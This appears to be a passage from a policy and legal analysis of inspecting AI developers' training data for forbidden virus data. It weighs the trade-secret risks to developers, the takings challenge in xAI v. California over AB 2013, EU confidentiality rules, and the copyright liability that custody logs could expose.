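The advantage from a secret method also shrinks as everyone else improves. In the experiment on Patel's website, better public data cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, public datasets would take around 20 months to match a secret method that halves the compute. Rivals can also improve in ways other than data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that overall efficiency improves by a factor of two to six a year, so a rival could become twice as efficient in 5 to 12 months without discovering the secret. Learning it would still help if its gains combine with those the rival has already made.

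*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a company's new pipeline matched DataComp-LM's 2024 filter with 34.4% less compute on a model with 3 billion parameters. This is the company's own result, at a small scale. The improvement took about two years, although a leading developer with more researchers would probably move faster.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a rival is about to spend $500 million on a training run when an inspector leaks a curation method that produces the same model with half the compute. The rival saves at most $250 million on this run, if the whole cost depends on compute, plus whatever it would have spent looking for the method.

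The saving falls quickly if the rival already knows part of the method. Let $C$ be the cost of the run without any of it, $m$ the efficiency gain from the full method and $r$ the gain from the part the rival has. Then

$$\text{saving} = C\left(\frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If the rival's own filters already make training 1.5 times as efficient, its run costs $333 million, and the leak saves it $83 million.

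If the rival would have found the method by itself within six months, the leak only helps with runs that start before then. A rival that starts one such run a year, and is equally likely to start it at any time, has a 50% chance of benefiting from the leak, which halves the expected saving for the year.

| What the rival already has | Saving on a run that starts now | Expected saving over a year if it would find the method in six months |
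|---|---|---|
| None of the method | $250 million | $125 million |
| A part that makes training 1.5 times as efficient | $83 million | $42 million |

These figures assume the method is certain to leak. If an inspection adds a 5% chance that the method reaches this rival, the rival's expected saving is between about $2 million and $12.5 million.

The assumption that a method would halve compute is also generous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined improvements to language model training and found that only a handful gave nearly a twofold gain or more, while most gave less than a 1.5-fold gain. A 1.5-fold gain that was entirely new to the rival would save it at most $167 million.

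On the other hand, the rival's saving can be smaller than the developer's loss. The rival might still spend the full $500 million, get a model that would otherwise have cost it $1 billion, and use it to win customers. Several rivals could learn the method and use it in several runs. The RAND report warns that a leak could wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. An older essay, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, predicts that the secrets of leading companies will matter more than having 10 or 100 times as many chips, but that prediction is about entirely new training methods, including some based on synthetic data. An inspector who came across one of those could do far more damage than the estimate suggests, so there is reason to keep inspectors away from research unrelated to the rule they are checking.

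### What a check for forbidden data requires

A verifier enforcing the ban on dangerous virus data needs to know whether any of that data went into training, but not why the permitted data works so well.

| Item | Value to a rival | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | High for an obscure source that others can also obtain, low for a well-known one | The suppliers' names and what they delivered |
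| Mixture shares | Moderate, because they suit one developer's data and model size | The total amount of data and the share in the forbidden class |
| Filter rules and cut-offs | High for the examples of good text, lower for the cut-offs | The filter that removes forbidden data |
| Synthetic-data prompts | Possibly high, but hard to measure | The finished text and a link to any source document |
| Training order | High for the choice of data in the later stages | Proof that the records cover every stage |
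| The data itself | Highest, since it contains the result of all the other choices | A software search of all of it |

The data itself is the only item that is both very valuable to rivals and essential to the verifier. Its size offers some protection, since at about four bytes per token, Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens take up about 24 terabytes, which nobody can memorise or easily carry out unnoticed. A search that returns only the matches reveals little else, but letting inspectors read documents at random would reveal more, because even a modest sample is enough to estimate the proportions of the mixture.

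Synthetic data is harder to check because it may have no source document to trace. For example, a developer could ask a model to write about viral transmissibility from what it already knows. The verifier would then have to examine the finished text. The verifier might also want to search the prompts for forbidden topics, but software could do this without showing inspectors the thousands of prompts on other topics.

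The examples that define good text and the records of failed experiments are very valuable to a rival but have no bearing on the ban. A developer can withhold both without weakening the check, provided that the search covers the data actually used in training, after all filtering and rewriting. Other rules would require more disclosure. To enforce a limit on synthetic data, for instance, the verifier would have to know at least what share of the mixture is synthetic.

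## Whether governments may compel disclosure of trade secrets

Publishing a trade secret ends the owner's legal right to it, because that right lasts only while the information stays secret. Telling someone who is legally bound to keep it confidential generally leaves the right intact. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the US Supreme Court explained that owners lose their property in a secret when they reveal it to people who have no obligation to protect it.

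Suppose a developer's model improved after training on an obscure archive of repair manuals. If the developer publishes the archive's name, competitors are free to use that information, and no court can make it secret again. The developer can instead disclose the name only to an inspector bound to confidentiality, and still sue a competitor that steals it. If the inspector tips off one rival, the developer could ask a court to stop that rival from using the tip, but that would not help once the name had spread.

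Companies routinely rely on this rule because they can't build a model without telling employees what goes into it. xAI asked for AB 2013 to be suspended in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), where it says that all its employees sign confidentiality provisions and can open only the datasets they need, for as long as they need them. It also cites court orders protecting AI training data in lawsuits as evidence that such data are trade secrets. Such orders usually let the other side's lawyers see material if they keep it confidential, which would make no sense if showing it to them ended the secrecy.

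### When a government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment lets the US government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation, and the same rule binds the states. Under the Monsanto ruling, trade secrets can be property for this purpose, but a company can't block a federal disclosure programme as an uncompensated taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards.

Courts recognise two kinds of taking. In a per se taking, the government seizes or occupies property and owes compensation however good its reasons. In a regulatory taking, the government leaves the property with the owner but restricts it so severely that the owner is owed compensation. To decide whether a rule goes that far, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): whether the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably based its investment, how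 much economic damage it does, and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose.

The outcome of the Monsanto case depended on how the company could expect the government to use its information. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their formulas and safety data before they could sell a product. Congress twice changed what the agency could do with this information, and Monsanto's rights changed too, as the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) recounts.

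| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing specific | No, because nobody had promised secrecy in an industry that had long caused public concern |
| Between 1972 and 1978 | The EPA could not publish what a company had marked as a trade secret | Yes, because the law had promised secrecy |
| After 1978 | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data, secret or not | No, because the company knew the terms and chose to sell |

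A custody law that promised confidentiality would give developers the protection Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978. If the government later published their data mixtures despite that promise, it would probably owe them money.

*Stolfi* matters for AI because the Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California as well as Oregon, where the case began. Oregon makes drug companies report the costs, profits and reasons behind large price increases. It puts the reports online but leaves out trade secrets, unless the public interest requires their publication. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, argued that any use of this exception would be a taking of property. Drug companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and Oregon had published none of those claimed secrets when the court ruled. This is only modest evidence that a regulator can keep secrets,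 because the state's lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have influenced Oregon's restraint.

The court ruled for Oregon, reasoning that companies knew about the exception and could stop selling there if they valued their secrets more. It found only that publication would not always upset reasonable expectations, so a company could still sue over a particular secret. PhRMA (2026) overstated the ruling when it asked the Supreme Court to review the case, complaining that it would prevent drug companies from ever claiming a taking. xAI (2026) supported PhRMA's request, saying that the ruling harms it even though it is outside the drug industry.

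### What California requires

AB 2013 protects developers less than the Oregon law does because, as Hattingh points out, it has no exception for trade secrets. It exempts only systems used solely for security, operating aircraft or federal national security. Developers of other systems must publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from the court's order. xAI objects to some of these topics more strongly than others.

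| Topics | xAI's position in its motion |
|---|---|
| The sources or owners of the datasets; how they further the system's purpose; how many data points they contain, which may be a range; what types of data points they contain; whether the developer bought or licensed them | These are trade secrets |
| Whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent; personal information; aggregate consumer information; whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data; whether it used synthetic data | These are trade secrets if the law demands more than a yes or no |
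| When the data were collected; when the developer first used them | No specific claim of secrecy |

Developers must say whether they cleaned the data and, if so, why. The list of required topics is also open-ended, and xAI complains that it can't tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. The law sets no penalty of its own, so California's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to Popular AI, his department has asked for money to do so.

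### xAI's takings claim

xAI argues first that AB 2013 is a per se taking. It relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. The farmers lost their right to exclude others, and xAI says the same right is the whole point of a trade secret.

Hattingh knows of nobody who has won this argument for a trade secret. xAI would have to show that the summary itself reveals a trade secret, not just clues to one. Publishing a secret also destroys it rather than transferring it to the government, so the usual reasoning about seized property does not fit well.

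*Stolfi* also weighs against xAI here, because the Ninth Circuit applied the regulatory takings test, as the Supreme Court had in Monsanto's case. But a court could still treat xAI's argument as a separate question, because it concerns the right to exclude, whereas PhRMA had argued that publication would destroy all the value of its secrets.

xAI's alternative claim, that the law is a regulatory taking, depends on the three factors.

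xAI began developing models in March and April 2023, before the bill appeared in January 2024, but the law covers models released since January 2022. Hattingh accepts that covering earlier models weakens one of California's best arguments, that developers can avoid disclosure by staying out of the state, because they can't undo past sales. But he doubts that anyone could reasonably have expected a new industry to stay unregulated, particularly in California, which already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides.

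The dates also weaken xAI's case for its newer models. The governor signed the law in September 2024, and xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, so it chose to offer both in California knowing the law's terms. But the Ninth Circuit relied partly on the drug industry's history of regulation, which goes back to 1906, and AI developers have no comparable history.

In its motion, xAI illustrates how a rival could exploit a list of sources by describing a company that trains a legal model on the obvious court websites and also on Justia, a legal website, or the Government Publishing Office's documents. An invented example using two well-known sources is weak evidence of the economic damage xAI would suffer from disclosure. A judge would need to know what a real dataset improved, by how much, and whether a rival could obtain that dataset. xAI could submit this evidence under seal, so secrecy is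 no reason to omit it.

**Character of the government's action.** xAI claims that AB 2013 helps competitors more than consumers, that developers can't mark anything as confidential, and that nobody weighs the public's need for a particular disclosure. Hattingh answers that researchers and journalists can use information that ordinary customers can't. For instance, collection dates show where a model's knowledge may be out of date, and sources help outsiders assess the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants material that makes a model behave unsafely.

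Hattingh concedes to xAI on this factor that the public's interest in training data is less obvious than its interest in, say, the ingredients of food, and that disclosure to regulators in a more controlled setting could plausibly serve some of that interest. The second concession weakens the case for publication but helps the case for a custody regime. Under the biological treaty, the public would want to know whether a developer had obeyed the ban, and a verifier could announce that without publishing any data sources.

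The strongest precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had ordered tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and it planned to publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. A federal appeals court held that this would be a taking. In the passages xAI quotes, the lead opinion called the economic impact "potentially tremendous" because the lists would make the products much easier to copy. It required a state that destroys valuable secrets to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

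In *Reilly*, a court treated ingredient lists as valuable secrets, which complicates the coalition's comparison of AB 2013 to an ingredient label. But a ranked list of ingredients for every brand reveals much more than a summary of broad data categories. It resembles a data mixture, which AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose but a verifier might see. The ruling also doesn't bind California courts. The damage it describes comes from publication, so it would do little to help a developer resist an inspector who must keep the information confidential.

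### The ruling and the appeal

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It wants a permanent ban on enforcement, according to Goodwin. As a precaution it also published a short summary, which it says reveals no trade secrets, but it fears that California will demand more. On 16 January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* records a hearing on 23 February and a last submission from xAI on 2 March.

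Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March. He found the takings claim unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled" (quoted by Chambers), because xAI had described the industry in general rather than its own secrets. According to Mondaq, the ruling leaves the claim open if xAI produces better evidence.

xAI came closer with its argument that California was forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. The company wanted strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. Judge Bernal instead treated the summary as commercial speech, because it informs people who are choosing between products. Under the test he applied, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" to claim that no consumer could make use of the information. Yet he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in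 the end, as The Volokh Conspiracy shows, since further evidence might reveal that the summaries are of limited use or that the law demands too much.

He found the argument that the law is too vague less persuasive. He noted that AB 2013 lists what developers must cover, and that xAI had used "dataset", a word it claimed was unclear, without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports.

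The court can block part of a disclosure law and allow the rest, as it did in the climate decision. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the judges let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and financial risk. They could likewise allow required disclosure on some of AB 2013's twelve topics and block it on others.

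The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force. The court's decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case, so nobody has yet decided whether xAI's datasets are trade secrets or whether the law amounts to a taking of them.

Hattingh, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, expects companies to try the takings argument against other disclosure laws. He thinks California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are safer from it because they concern catastrophic risks and exempt trade secrets, but he adds that such exemptions cause their own problems. One problem, suggested by the thousands of claims in Oregon, is that companies may label a great deal as secret when doing so keeps it off a public website.

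### Confidentiality in the EU

The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, but it keeps the details in a confidential file. Developers of general-purpose models must document where their training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it, and must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Article 74 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the rules for those systems apply, national authorities will be able to demand full access to the training datasets themselves where they need it.

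Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only data strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers. A developer could therefore object if an official checking for virus genomes asked for a complete table of mixture shares, because the check doesn't need one. Officials must also secure the data they receive and delete it when they no longer need it.

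Secrecy under Article 78 is not absolute. The article preserves exceptions in EU trade secret law that protect journalists and whistleblowers. It also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate protection. Anyone in the EU can also ask an EU institution for documents. The institution must withhold them if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless it finds an overriding public interest in disclosure.

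European developers have no exact equivalent of the American takings claim against disclosure rules. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, but legislators may limit both if the limits are proportionate to a legitimate aim. Confidential access is easier to defend under this test than publication, because it allows the same check with less harm to the developer.

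### If an official leaks

Under the EU's founding treaties, officials must keep business secrets even after they leave their posts, and the EU must compensate for damage its staff cause in the course of their duties. A developer would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach that caused it a real loss. In *Adams v. Commission* (1985), the EU's top court held the Commission liable to an informant after it gave his former employer, a drug company, documents that helped identify him. The court halved his damages because he had been careless too. If the official worked for a member state, the developer would generally have to sue under that country's law.

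In the United States, a federal official who discloses a trade secret without legal authority commits a crime and can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The company that owns the secret can't sue under that statute, but it can seek compensation for a taking if the government deliberately publishes what it promised to keep secret. This is harder if an official acted against orders, because the government never authorised the disclosure. The company may then have to sue the government for negligence or a similar wrong. The drug maker Jerome Stevens did so after the Food and Drug Administration posted its manufacturing secrets online, and in 2005 an appeals court allowed its claim to go ahead.

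A developer could also sue the official personally, or a competitor that knowingly used the leak. In all these cases, the developer is compensated late, and only for losses it can prove. A rival that saves $83 million with a stolen filter has a strong reason to hide where it got the idea, which can make those losses hard to prove.

### What a confidential custody regime could require

Congress could carry out the biological treaty by requiring large developers to keep records of their training data and let inspectors search the data under a strict duty of confidence. This law would be easier to defend in court than AB 2013 because developers would keep their secrets, and inspection rules announced before they collected their data would upset few reasonable expectations. The Supreme Court also said in *Cedar Point* that the government may generally require access for reasonable health and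 safety inspections as a condition of a permit or licence, so Congress could strengthen the scheme by requiring a licence to train large models, with inspection as a condition.

Inspectors would still have to limit their demands to what is needed to enforce the ban, since a demand for records of unrelated experiments would be harder to defend as reasonable. The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches would probably also entitle a developer to have a judge or other neutral official review a demand before it faced a penalty for refusing. The Supreme Court required such a review for police inspections of hotel registers in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), though it makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries. In the EU, Article 78 shows that lawmakers can combine extensive access with confidentiality, but searching a general-purpose model's entire training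 corpus for forbidden data would probably require new legislation.

American courts have not decided how far a government can rely on the argument that developers accept disclosure in return for the right to sell. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply that argument to farmers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop, observing that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A model trained on pandemic viruses looks more like the pesticide, but it is less clear how a judge would see an ordinary chatbot whose developer must open its training data to prove that the data contains no viruses. The argument is also weak for a model that a company trains only for its own use.

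The courts also have not settled what happens when the inspector works for another country. Confidential disclosure preserves a trade secret because a court can enforce the recipient's duty to keep it. But American courts may have no power over a foreign inspector who returns home with a developer's filter rules. If the treaty gave the developer no other remedy, the developer could argue that the government had forced it to reveal its secrets to someone with no effective duty to keep them.

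## Whether inspection records would feed copyright lawsuits

A court can order a developer to hand over its own copy of its records, even if a duty of confidence bars the inspector from passing them to a rival. Copyright owners would want the custody log because it is a dated list, protected against later changes, of what the developer took and where it got each item.

### What a custody log would prove

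An author who sues over training data has to show that the developer copied her book. She can rarely tell this from the model, so her lawyers need discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. To reach discovery, she needs enough public facts to make her claim plausible. A log entry showing that the developer downloaded her novel from a pirate library on 3 March 2021 would settle whether, when and how the developer copied it.

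Two European cases show how much evidence about training data matters. The Hungarian publisher Like Company claims that Google trained its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's top court, recommended that the court not answer the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had used the articles, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. The American music generator Suno, by contrast, had admitted training on the songs at issue before the German rights society GEMA sued it, according to GEMA's statement in Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*. A Munich court found Suno liable in 2026.

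Good records also make it easier for many owners to sue together. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over pirated books that Anthropic had collected while developing Claude. Judge William Alsup let them represent the owners of books from two pirate libraries, whose catalogues identified the titles. He excluded a third collection, Books3, because its files identified their contents less reliably. A complete custody log would reliably identify the contents of every source in a training corpus, which would remove that obstacle.

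A log would add less legal risk for a developer already in court, which has to preserve and produce relevant records anyway, than for a company that keeps poor records or would otherwise have deleted them before anyone threatened to sue.

### Training on a work and obtaining it

US law excuses some unlicensed copying as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the work. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use because the training served a very different purpose from the books themselves. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But he rejected its fair use defence for downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library.

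According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), Judge William Alsup did not decide whether a company may pirate a book solely to train on it, because Anthropic had kept copies even after deciding not to use them for future training. Under his reasoning, an inspection log could help a developer that bought its books and badly damage one that took them from a pirate library.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers about 482,000 listed works at roughly $3,000 each, before legal fees, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). By April, owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of them. Anthropic can still be sued over books missing from the list, its future conduct and anything Claude writes, so a log that revealed more pirated books could lead to new claims. Because of the settlement, no appeals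 court will review Alsup's ruling.

How a developer obtained its data matters in other cases too. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey* but warned that training would often not be fair use. He has since let the authors pursue a claim that Meta uploaded copyrighted books through BitTorrent, file-sharing software that usually sends pieces of a file to other users while downloading it. In Munich, Suno lost partly because it got the songs by bypassing YouTube's download restrictions, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports. The training took place in the United States, and the German court applied American law to it, rejecting Suno's fair use defence. Suno said it was considering an appeal.

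Courts have not settled whether training itself is lawful. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. ROSS had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. The court ruled that this was not fair use, partly because it harmed a growing market for licensing the summaries as training data. But ROSS's tool only retrieved existing passages, and National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* notes that the court did not resolve the broader questions about generative AI.

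*New York Times v. OpenAI* may test those questions more directly. The newspaper sued in December 2023, and other publishers have joined it. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and were still waiting in early November 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). The US Justice Department supports OpenAI, arguing that the public benefits of training far outweigh any harm to competition (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case*, 2026). Another judge heard fair use arguments in October in a suit by music publishers over Claude's training on song lyrics, but did not rule at the hearing.

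European law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), Szpunar thinks it generally covers training if the developer had lawful access and the owner had not opted out, but his opinion does not bind the court. A Munich court took a narrower view in November 2025, ruling in GEMA's lawsuit against OpenAI that song lyrics a model has memorised are copies and that the exception does not cover them, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. OpenAI has appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical patterns and don't store retrievable copies.

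A log would be useful evidence under either legal system, especially if it records the source of each work, how it was accessed and any opt-out in force on the day of collection. Many plaintiffs might want such a log. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

### How much a developer could owe

American copyright owners can ask for statutory damages, a sum per work that doesn't depend on proving a loss. The work must generally have been registered with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication. Owners who registered too late can claim only their actual losses and the profits the infringement brought the developer, both of which are hard to prove for one book among millions. All owners must sue within three years, which many courts count from when the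 owner discovered, or should have discovered, the copying.

The usual award is between $750 and $30,000 per work. It can rise to $150,000 if the developer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk, which the law calls wilful infringement. It can fall to $200 if the developer had no reason to know it was infringing. Awards are counted per work, so a developer that copied one novel ten times would face a single award for it.

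The dates in a log could therefore help either side. If they show that a developer copied a book before its late registration, the owner cannot claim statutory damages for that copying. A record of repeated downloads from a site that employees knew was illegal supports a finding of wilfulness.

Suppose a log shows that a developer copied 500,000 registered works without permission, and a court rejects its fair use defence. The last column of the table estimates how much the log adds to the developer's expected cost if it raises the chance of having to pay by 10 percentage points. The 10-point increase is illustrative, since nobody has measured this effect.

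| Amount per work | Total for 500,000 works | Expected cost added by the log |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual statutory minimum | $375 million | $37.5 million |
| About $3,000, as in the Bartz settlement | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $75 billion | $7.5 billion |

The earlier estimate put a rival's expected gain from a leaked curation method at $12.5 million, and even the smallest added cost is three times that. For a developer with many unlicensed works, copyright may be a much stronger reason to resist inspection than trade secrets.

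The maximum of $150,000 per work is a poor guide to what companies pay. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* put Anthropic's potential damages at trial in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $200 billion would require more than 1.3 million works at the maximum rate, almost three times as many as the settlement covers. Anthropic had downloaded over 7 million pirated books, but the settlement's list left out duplicates and books without timely registration.

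The number of works can matter as much as the amount for each. In the case against OpenAI, the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, which would come to $8.1 billion at the minimum amount per work. But the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. If a court treated every 100 articles as one compilation, the minimum total would fall to $81 million.

The music publishers' second suit against Anthropic covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, roughly the maximum damages for every song combined. *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit's claims on 4 November 2026 but let the publishers amend and refile them.

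Records of how a developer cleaned its data create a separate risk. In their first suit, the publishers allege that Anthropic chose a text-extraction tool that stripped copyright notices from lyrics. Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* reports that the complaint draws heavily on Anthropic's internal records, which the publishers obtained through discovery. Knowingly removing such notices to enable or hide infringement carries damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, even for unregistered works. A custody log that listed the extraction tool used on each source would give plaintiffs a starting point for similar claims.

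### How courts have let opponents inspect training data

Courts have already had to let copyright plaintiffs examine training data while keeping it confidential. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to inspect its data at the company's offices, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They could not bring recording devices or copy the training data into their notes. Court orders of this kind usually limit printing and require each side to name its experts in advance, so that the other can object to someone who works for a competitor.

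The New York Times and the Daily News had trouble with a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI gave them two virtual machines (isolated computers that exist only in software) to search its training data. In November 2024 the newspapers told the court that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not its folder structure or file names. The newspapers said they therefore couldn't use the recovered files to determine where their articles had been used in OpenAI's models, and that they had to redo a week's work.

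The newspapers said they had no reason to think OpenAI had erased the results deliberately. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested. Whoever was right, the setup let one party's mistake destroy the other's evidence. A verifier could reduce this risk by having the machine send a signed copy of the search results to storage the developer can't alter. The newspapers also complained that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data. A custody regime could require developers to build a tool for searching their data before any dispute arose.

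Court orders have been less effective at keeping what lawyers learn out of public view. In September 2026 a judge unsealed filings by the Times that quoted internal messages from OpenAI and Microsoft. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* reports that in one message, the head of ChatGPT called OpenAI's products an "existential threat" to publishers. The underlying documents remain sealed or redacted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*, but the quotations alone were embarrassing. In one, an OpenAI researcher told the company's president about a "hack" to get around the Times's paywall.

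These messages are much more revealing than a log of files and dates. Inspectors checking for dangerous viruses wouldn't need them, so a custody regime could leave them out. But if the log listed a paywalled article with no licence attached, the Times's lawyers would know which messages to ask for.

### Whether plaintiffs could reach the verifier's files

A plaintiff could subpoena the verifier. If the verifier is a US federal agency, it may tell its staff not to comply, as agencies often do in private lawsuits, and the plaintiff would then have to challenge the refusal in court. A judge may also refuse a request if the plaintiff can get the same records more easily from the developer. So protecting the verifier's files does little good if the developer keeps an unprotected copy.

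In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the government demanded a company's own copies of reports the company had filed with the Census Bureau. The law required the bureau to keep the reports confidential, but the Supreme Court held that this did not cover the copies in the company's files. Congress changed the law the next year to protect those copies. A custody law that promised confidentiality only for what the verifier holds would likewise leave the developer's own copies unprotected.

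Freedom-of-information requests are less of a threat. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court read this to cover information that a business keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Congress could remove any doubt by exempting custody logs by name. But neither exemption would by itself prevent a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit. The act generally doesn't apply to private auditors, though litigants could still subpoena them.

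A leak could do more harm because copyright owners would learn from it whom to sue. An illustrator who saw her portfolio in a leaked log could file a claim and then ask for the original log through discovery. The developer might get damages from the leaker, but it would still have to defend itself against the illustrator.

Inspection could also cause a developer to lose its legal privilege, which keeps confidential advice from its lawyers out of court. A lawyer's memo on whether a source was legal would be privileged, unlike the log itself, which is a record of facts. But most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives privileged material to the government can't withhold it from other opponents. The Ninth Circuit took this position in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even though the government had agreed to keep the material confidential. Developers should therefore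 keep legal advice out of the log. Congress could also give developers the protection it gives banks, which can show privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else.

### Whether a developer would rather pay the penalty

Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule because the penalty is smaller than the copyright or privacy liability that honest disclosure could bring. Their main example is California's AB 2013, which the state would probably enforce with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs could not collect these penalties. To sue over a violation, they would have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, not merely because it used their work.

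The comparison can be written as a simple condition. Let $F$ be the penalty for not disclosing and $q$ the chance of having to pay it. Let $L$ be the copyright liability and $\Delta p$ the amount by which disclosure raises the chance of paying that. If money is all that matters, the developer does better by staying silent when

$$qF < \Delta p \cdot L$$

With liability of $1.5 billion and an increase of 10 percentage points, the right-hand side is $150 million. At $2,500 per violation, California would need 60,000 violations to reach that sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. Nobody knows whether a court would count a missing summary as one violation or as one per customer.

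European fines could change the calculation. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. Staying silent would then save money only if the chance of such a fine were below 25%. In March 2026, before the Commission could impose these fines, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from the leading developers in the required form. This fits Shen and colleagues' argument, but the developers may equally have wanted to hide their sources from competitors.

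The argument is strongest for developers exposed to large copyright claims. If a company bought or licensed its data, or courts decide that its copying was fair use, $L$ is small and an honest log costs little. For a company with millions of pirated books, a higher fine might not be enough to secure an honest log, especially if the company fears a finding of wilfulness. It might also prefer a false log to no log. A custody regime could impose non-financial penalties, such as refusing permission to train large models. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime.

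### Ways to keep inspection records out of lawsuits

Congress has restricted the use of safety records in lawsuits before. People who sue for damages after a plane crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, though they can still gather the facts themselves. Congress also protects records that local governments compile to find dangerous roads for a federal safety programme. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld this protection but ruled that it does not cover records that another agency, such as the police, collected for its own purposes.

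A custody law could make the same distinction. Copyright plaintiffs could not obtain or use the log, but they could still demand purchase records, emails and crawler settings that the developer would have kept anyway. Without this distinction, a developer could shield all its evidence of copying by keeping it only in the log.

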